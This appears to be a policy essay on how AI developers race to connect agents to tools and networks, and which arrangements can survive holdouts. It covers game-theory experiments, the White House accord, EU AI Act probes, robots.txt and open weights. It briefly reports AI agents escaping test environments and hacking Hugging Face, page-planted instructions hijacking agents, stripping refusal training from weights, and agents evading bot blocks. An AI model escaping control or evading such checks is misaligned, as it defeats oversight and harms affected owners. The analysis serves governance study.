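Two copiers, who each repeat the other's previous move, will play the same move until the end if they both open with Safe or both open with Unsafe. If one opens with Safe and the other with Unsafe, they swap moves every round. In the version of the model where successful strategies spread fastest, always choosing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10 percent. The copier that opened with Unsafe did best at 60 percent, and the copier that opened with Safe did best at 90 percent.

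For AI developers, evidence of following doesn't automatically support connecting first. A developer whose rivals copy it has more reason to hold back, because its decision affects several systems. But rivals can copy restraint only if they can see it. Players in the experiment saw each other's choices after every round, whereas competitors won't notice if a company quietly decides not to give an agent some form of access.

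### The same race with language models

In August 2026 a larger team, including the same two researchers, had language models play the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the human participants. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often, 17 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite most often, 83 percent of the time. The human average was 56 percent.

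The researchers also measured how much each piece of information helped a statistical model predict a player's next move. For humans, the opponent's previous move helped most. The language models had no common pattern.

| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1 to 5 | Predictive weight of the opponent's previous move |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
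| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but its opponent's last move was a weak predictor of its next one. Someone who looked only at the averages would have wrongly concluded that it played like a human.

It would be a different mistake to read Claude Opus 5's 43 percent in the table as a sign that it followed its opponent closely. The model chose Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its opponent, another copy of the same model, did the same, so each player's moves predicted the other's even though both were responding to the risk. Two AI companies that release similar agents in the same month may likewise be responding to the same market.

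Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. Adding players did not steadily increase Unsafe choices. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. These results are weak evidence about competition because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players.

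Telling a model that it was playing for an executive with a strong appetite for risk, rather than a very cautious one, raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's rate of Unsafe play in this game therefore depends partly on the instructions the experimenter chooses.

A model can also make a valid move without understanding the game. The researchers tested a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. Larger and newer models would probably do better, but the result is a good reason to check what a model understands before calling its moves strategic.

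### From the game to real companies

We can't infer from either experiment how likely a real company is to follow a competitor. The human participants spent about 20 minutes on the task and could earn a bonus of up to £5. They had one opponent, whom they could not talk to, and no customers, regulators or reputation to worry about. An executive with a company at stake may be more cautious than the participants were, or less cautious if investors are waiting for a return.

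The game also leaves out harm to others. A setback affected only the player who suffered it, whereas Hugging Face had to clean up after OpenAI's agents. Some people who gambled with their own bonus might have refused to gamble with a stranger's, while others might have taken more risks if someone else bore the losses. The experiment can't show which, because players never faced that choice.

Real companies can also respond in ways the game didn't allow. OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Nvidia built a version with more protections, and Google tested its agent privately. In the game, all three would have had to choose Safe or Unsafe again.

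Companies' own planning records would be better evidence. If Anthropic scheduled its link to Zapier before OpenAI's launch on 23 March 2023, the launch did not cause it. If the project first appeared in Anthropic's plans on 24 March, competitive pressure would be much harder to rule out.

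## Which arrangements could survive a holdout

Competitors rarely see one another's plans, so a shared limit on connections has to work even if some of them want to ignore it. A holdout is an actor who never joins such a limit, or who joins and then breaks it. How much a holdout matters depends on who can defect, whether anyone would notice, whether people could undo the holdout's connection, and whether the limit binds those who never agreed to it.

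### When breaking a rule pays

A developer that cares only about its own interests will keep a rule if:

Chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

If a forbidden connection would earn a developer 10 and the penalty is 100, the chance of detection must exceed 10 percent to deter it. At 5 percent, the expected penalty is 5, so the developer connects. A penalty of 300 would deter the developer, but only if it could pay. A start-up with assets of 50 can't lose more than 50, so the chance of catching it must exceed 20 percent, whatever the official fine.

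The gain from breaking a limit can grow as more developers comply. Suppose customers will pay a total of 50 a year for connected agents. Five developers who all sell them earn 10 each. If four hold back, the fifth can earn the whole 50, and the chance of detection must then exceed 50 percent to deter it. A limit may therefore be hardest to enforce when almost every developer is complying.

Quick detection reduces the gain from connecting. If inspectors were certain to find and close the fifth developer's connection within a month, the developer would earn about 4, so a penalty of 5 would be enough to deter it.

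Penalties can also prevent accidents. In the earlier example of a leaky test environment, the developer wouldn't pay 3 for a barrier that saved it only 2. The barrier removes a 10 percent chance of an accident, so if an accident carried a fine of 100, the barrier would save the developer a further 10 multiplied by the chance of detection. Once the chance of detection passes 10 percent, the total saving exceeds 3 and the developer buys the barrier.

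### Voluntary pledges

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's new term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should set up internal controls on its most advanced models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. The companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

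The clause on unintended access comes closest to limiting connectivity. Business Standard's *US AI accord* links the clause's importance to companies now connecting advanced models to software tools and other systems. But under the clause, developers can still make any connection they intend. A company could give its agent control of a customer's bank account and still keep its promise, as long as the agent did only what the company intended.

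The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies then agreed with the government. By 31 December, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

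A company that breaks the accord has little to fear from it. According to Business Today's *Trump's AI push*, the signatories choose their own evaluators, decide whether to publish the findings and face no stated penalty. Detecting a breach therefore wouldn't deter companies unless exposure harmed them in some other way. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and a company that broke it could lose public trust. But suppose a breach would gain the company 10 units and exposure would lose it 20. The risk would deter the company only if the public had a better than even chance of finding out, which an auditor who reports only to the company's board doesn't provide.

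The auditor also has a financial interest in keeping its client. According to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Accenture may do the job honestly, but rivals will want to know who can end the contract when they decide whether to trust its findings.

The accord could still help companies that would hold back if they trusted one another, as in the assurance game. They would need to see one another's audits, or at least summaries that follow a common standard. Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

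Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the White House meeting without signing the accord, as did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the text. Even a pledge reportedly drafted by the head of one of the companies did not get everyone at the meeting to sign, so a stricter one would probably attract fewer signatures.

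### Laws

A law can bind developers who never agreed to it, as long as they do business where it applies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* explains that makers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyber offences and AI acting outside human control. The Act requires them to address these risks, but not to keep any particular channel closed.

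Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a possible fine of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, which is $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. If the Commission had a 25 percent chance of discovering a breach, proving it and imposing the full fine, the expected penalty would be $150 million. The company could still expect to gain from a connection that added more than that to its profit.

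#### Does the law cover tests?

The first big case may concern the summer's test incidents. Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026, though it may wait until January. Officially, the Commission had only asked the companies for information and was studying their replies.

Some lawyers argue that the Act covers models on the market but not models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who partly agrees. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest the incidents could instead be treated as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

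If the lawyers are right, a developer could give an unreleased model wide access to the internet without breaking the Act. On the official's reading, the developer would be liable only after the model had escaped. The prospect of a fine could still make the developer more careful beforehand. But no fine can repair threshold harm, and a developer that thinks a disaster would destroy everyone, including the regulator, has no reason to fear being fined for one.

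Detection also depends heavily on the companies themselves. According to The Indian Express, both told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them. A regulator that wants such reports has to make hiding an accident cost more than reporting it. If a hidden accident has a 10 percent chance of coming out and would bring a fine of 100, the expected fine for hiding it is 10. The fine for a reported accident should then be less than 10, or the fine for a hidden one should be much more than 100.

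#### Amodei's proposals

In the United States, one of the more detailed plans comes from the head of a company that it would regulate. Amodei argues that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the measures he proposed in November:

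- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further

None of these requires a developer to withhold a particular connection. But evaluators inside the companies could check what unreleased models can reach, which outsiders can't see.

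An earlier framework from Anthropic, published in June, shows whom such a law might leave out. According to Quartz (2026), it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic), and only if the developer has more than $500 million in revenue from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. An independent programmer such as OpenClaw's creator would be far too small to be covered.

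Critics call this sort of plan regulatory capture, meaning companies shape the rules for their own benefit. David Sacks, who chairs Trump's science and technology advisory council, made the charge in September, after Amodei's first call for a slowdown. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes Sacks telling Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, since they lead the field and need nobody's permission. He added that they already face huge liability if their products cause a damaging cyberattack, and that China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies, which can't afford to comply.

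Sacks's case is stronger for training than for connections. If two companies lead by a wide margin, they can slow down the most advanced models by themselves, but they can't keep everyone else's agents offline. One online list that Staufer and colleagues consulted contains more than 600 agent products and systems.

Anthropic's June thresholds partly address the accusation of regulatory capture, because a start-up would face no new burden until it grew large. But each exemption that protects small competitors also allows one of them to be a holdout. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by exempting small companies from most rules while banning a few dangerous connections for everyone.

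Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist it.

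### Refusal at the receiving end

For every authorised connection, someone must offer the AI system a channel, and whoever controls the website, platform, account or machine at the receiving end must accept it. If a power company lets no AI into its grid's control room, developers can't connect theirs without breaking in, however many want to. The refusal protects that grid even if every other power company accepts AI connections.

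Giving owners a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse, because one cautious owner can prevent a connection that every developer wants to make. Owners may sometimes refuse a useful system, but they can change their minds later, whereas a disaster may be impossible to undo.

The owner still has to control the people who work for it. An engineer, a maintenance contractor or an equipment supplier might connect an AI assistant to the control room to save time. If each of twenty such people has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent. Keeping the control computers off any network would make this mistake harder to make.

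Refusal also fails when the owner wants the connection. A government can keep AI out of its weapons whatever developers do, but it can also press developers to allow it. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the developer wanted limits.

On the open web, some site will nearly always accept an AI agent. An agent that needs an email address, for example, can use any provider that will give it one. If there are 1,000 providers and each has an independent 99 percent chance of refusing agents, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. A provider that refuses protects its own service but doesn't keep the agent from getting an address elsewhere.

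#### Telling an agent from a person

A website can refuse AI agents only if it can recognise them. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents in their index had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only seven published stable identifying details that a website could check, such as the range of network addresses they use. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections.

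ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests. The website checks each digital signature against a key that OpenAI has published. A valid signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but an unsigned request could come from a person or any of the other agents. Signing is therefore more useful to sites that want to admit particular agents than to sites that want to keep all agents out.

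A site that guesses which visitors are agents will also block some people. Suppose 5 percent of a site's 10,000 daily visits come from agents, and its filter blocks 90 percent of them but also 2 percent of people. It stops 450 agents and 190 people, and 50 agents still get in. A shop might decide that losing 190 customers costs more than the agents do. A power company has few legitimate visitors to its control system, so it can block everyone who isn't on a short list of approved users.

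Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone, but the file is only a request. Staufer and colleagues found that agents acting for a user often ignore it, and that the company Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past systems that block bots. For 16 of the 30 agents they examined, they found no clear statement about robots.txt, the puzzles sites use to screen out bots, or how the agent gains access to websites.

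#### Platforms against agent makers

Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, defends ignoring robots.txt by comparing its agents to a human assistant who fetches a page for an employer. The comparison is partly fair, because a shop doesn't normally ask whether a customer is someone's assistant. But an agent can visit thousands of sites at once, and a stranger can hijack it more easily than a person, by leaving instructions on a page. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. The internet company Cloudflare also documented Perplexity crawlers that used generic identification to get around blocks.

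Platforms have more power when an agent maker uses an official channel. In October 2025, Meta barred companies whose main product is AI from WhatsApp's service for businesses. OpenAI had to remove ChatGPT from WhatsApp as a result, according to The Decoder's *EU launches antitrust probe into Meta's WhatsApp AI restrictions*.

Meta kept its own AI on WhatsApp, and that December the European Commission opened an investigation into whether it was abusing a dominant position. In Business Day's *EU launches competition probe into Meta over use of AI in WhatsApp* (2025), a WhatsApp spokesperson called the claims "baseless" and said outside chatbots had strained its systems. If a regulator can order a platform to admit rivals' AI, the platform is no longer free to refuse. A platform that shut out all agents for security reasons, including its own, could more easily defend its refusal.

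### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer's promise no longer controls what the model connects to. The people who download the weights have made no such promise, and they may live in countries where the law doesn't apply. The developer also can't rely on the model to refuse dangerous requests. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse.

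When a company releases a model under its own name, detection is almost certain, so a penalty only slightly larger than the gain would deter the release. But enforcement has to come before publication, because a fine afterward doesn't recall the copies. A single release from a country without the rule also gives the model to everyone.

Companies that host models could slow the spread of very capable ones. They could ask for proof of identity before letting someone download such a model, or remove versions with the safeguards stripped out. People who already had copies could still pass them on. Some defenders also rely on open-weight models, as Hugging Face's investigators did, and hosts would have to avoid shutting them out.

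Cloud providers, which rent out computers, could do more, because the largest models need hardware that few people own. A provider could check who its customers are, watch network traffic for signs of an attack and switch off a machine within minutes. But traffic from an agent that books travel may look much like traffic from one that commits fraud, and customers have good reasons for not wanting a provider to read their data.

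Suppose 1,000 people want to run a model with a dangerous connection, 800 of them rent computers, and the providers stop 90 percent of those, leaving 280 people who can still run it. If harm is proportional to the number of users, it has fallen by 72 percent. But if each of the 280 has an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one within a year is still 94 percent. Provider checks are therefore worth having against fraud, but they are a poor defence against a disaster that one user can cause.

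### Agreements between states

Governments could bind companies in their own countries and control their armed forces, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover many of the actors that matter most. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that Trump had turned down such cooperation despite progress at his summit with President Xi Jinping.

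The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In its account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

A spoken agreement leaves out the details needed to catch a violation. If an officer approves 1,000 AI-selected targets an hour, a human is involved in every decision but has only 3.6 seconds for each. A written rule could set a minimum review time, or name the weapons that must not be connected to an AI system.

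Even written rules can miss important cases. Patell and Guest cite an American bill from 2014, never enacted, that would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts. The bill defined these as combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that last more than a week. A quick attack by AI-derived weapons might not meet either condition.

#### How a state could make its promise believable

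Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their subject, what a state does with an overwhelming advantage, is broader than AI connections, but a promise to keep AI away from weapons raises the same problem. A state that plans to break the promise has every reason to sound sincere. Patell and Guest call private diplomatic assurances a standard example of cheap talk, because a state gives up nothing by making them.

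A state can make its words more believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds, each of which could apply to a promise to keep AI from controlling missiles:

- **Tying hands** means accepting a cost that falls due only if the state breaks its word. A president could make the promise publicly, so that voters and allies would punish a breach.
- **Sunk costs** are paid at once, whatever happens later. The state could scrap AI-guided missiles that it has already built.
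- **Instalment costs** fall due in the future, whatever the state does. It could sign long contracts with human operators, whom it would have to pay even if AI replaced them.
- **Reducible costs** are paid at once, but the state can recover them by keeping its word. It could leave a deposit with a neutral country.

Suppose secretly connecting AI to the missiles is worth 100 to the state, and each cost is 20. The table shows what the state ends up with.

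| Cost of 20 | If it keeps its word | If it breaks its word | Gain from breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Tying hands | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Sunk | −20 | 80 | 100 |
| Instalment | −20 | 80 | 100 |
| Reducible | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Sunk and instalment costs don't reduce the temptation to break the promise, which stays at 100. They could reveal good intentions if honest states alone would accept them, but Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state would accept them too, because it has even more to gain from making its rivals feel safe. Tying hands and reducible costs lower the temptation, but a cost of 20 is too small to remove it. A government can choose the size of a deposit more easily than the amount of reputation it would lose. With a deposit of 120, breaking the promise would leave it 20 worse off.

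The deposit works only if someone detects the breach. If the chance of detection is 50 percent, the expected loss from a deposit of 120 is 60, which is less than the gain from cheating. The chance would have to exceed 83 percent for the expected loss to outweigh the gain.

Patell and Guest suggest AI chips as a possible deposit. The United States could keep many of its chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The host could also cut the data link, which would disconnect any system running on the chips. But a state with very powerful AI might be able to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest also think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

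#### Promises that have to last

A deposit that looks huge now may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government's intentions change because new leaders take office or current ones change their minds. A president who sincerely promises to keep AI away from missiles can't guarantee that a successor will agree.

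The surest kind of promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make the forbidden act impossible. In the missile example, the state could build launch controls that cannot receive commands from a computer. The locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation are a partial precedent. They restrain individuals, but the military as a whole can still launch.

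Other states would also have to believe the guarantee. Inspectors could confirm that a launcher had no link to an AI system, but they couldn't easily show that no secret launcher had one, or that engineers wouldn't add one later. Patell and Guest discuss the same difficulty with AI systems, where proving that no secret system exists might require invasive tracking of a country's computers.

They conclude that a credible promise is hard to make if everyone is certain that one state will gain overwhelming power. It becomes easier if rivals are unsure, because a little reassurance may be enough to keep them from a preventive attack. Several weak measures together might provide that reassurance. Public statements on human control could be one of them, particularly if both governments put the same wording in writing.

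### How many holdouts each arrangement can bear

The table ranks the arrangements from the one that can bear the most holdouts to the one that can bear the fewest.

| Arrangement | Holdouts it can bear | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the owner of a closed system, such as a power grid | Any number of developers | The owner or a contractor lets AI in, or an agent breaks in |
| Law in a large market | Developers that object but need to sell there | A developer outside its reach, or a gain larger than the expected fine |
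| Checks by hosts and cloud providers | Some users, if harm is proportional | Users with their own hardware |
| Agreement between major states | States and companies too weak to do comparable harm | One major state that cheats in secret |
| Voluntary pledge | A few, while customers stay with the signatories | A popular product from a company that never signed |
| Agreement not to publish a model's weights | None with a comparable model | One release |

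The middle of the ranking is the least certain. An agreement between the United States and China could move above EU law if both countries enforced it as domestic law. A voluntary pledge would move up if customers bought only from companies that kept it.

For threshold harm, most of the differences between arrangements disappear. If the remaining developers are certain to connect, a law that stops nine developers out of ten fails, as does a pledge that stops only two. Refusal by the owner can still work if the disaster requires access to that owner's system. A legislature could also require owners to refuse. Such a rule would be easier to enforce against owners such as power companies, because they are far fewer than the people who can download a model and inspectors can easily locate them.
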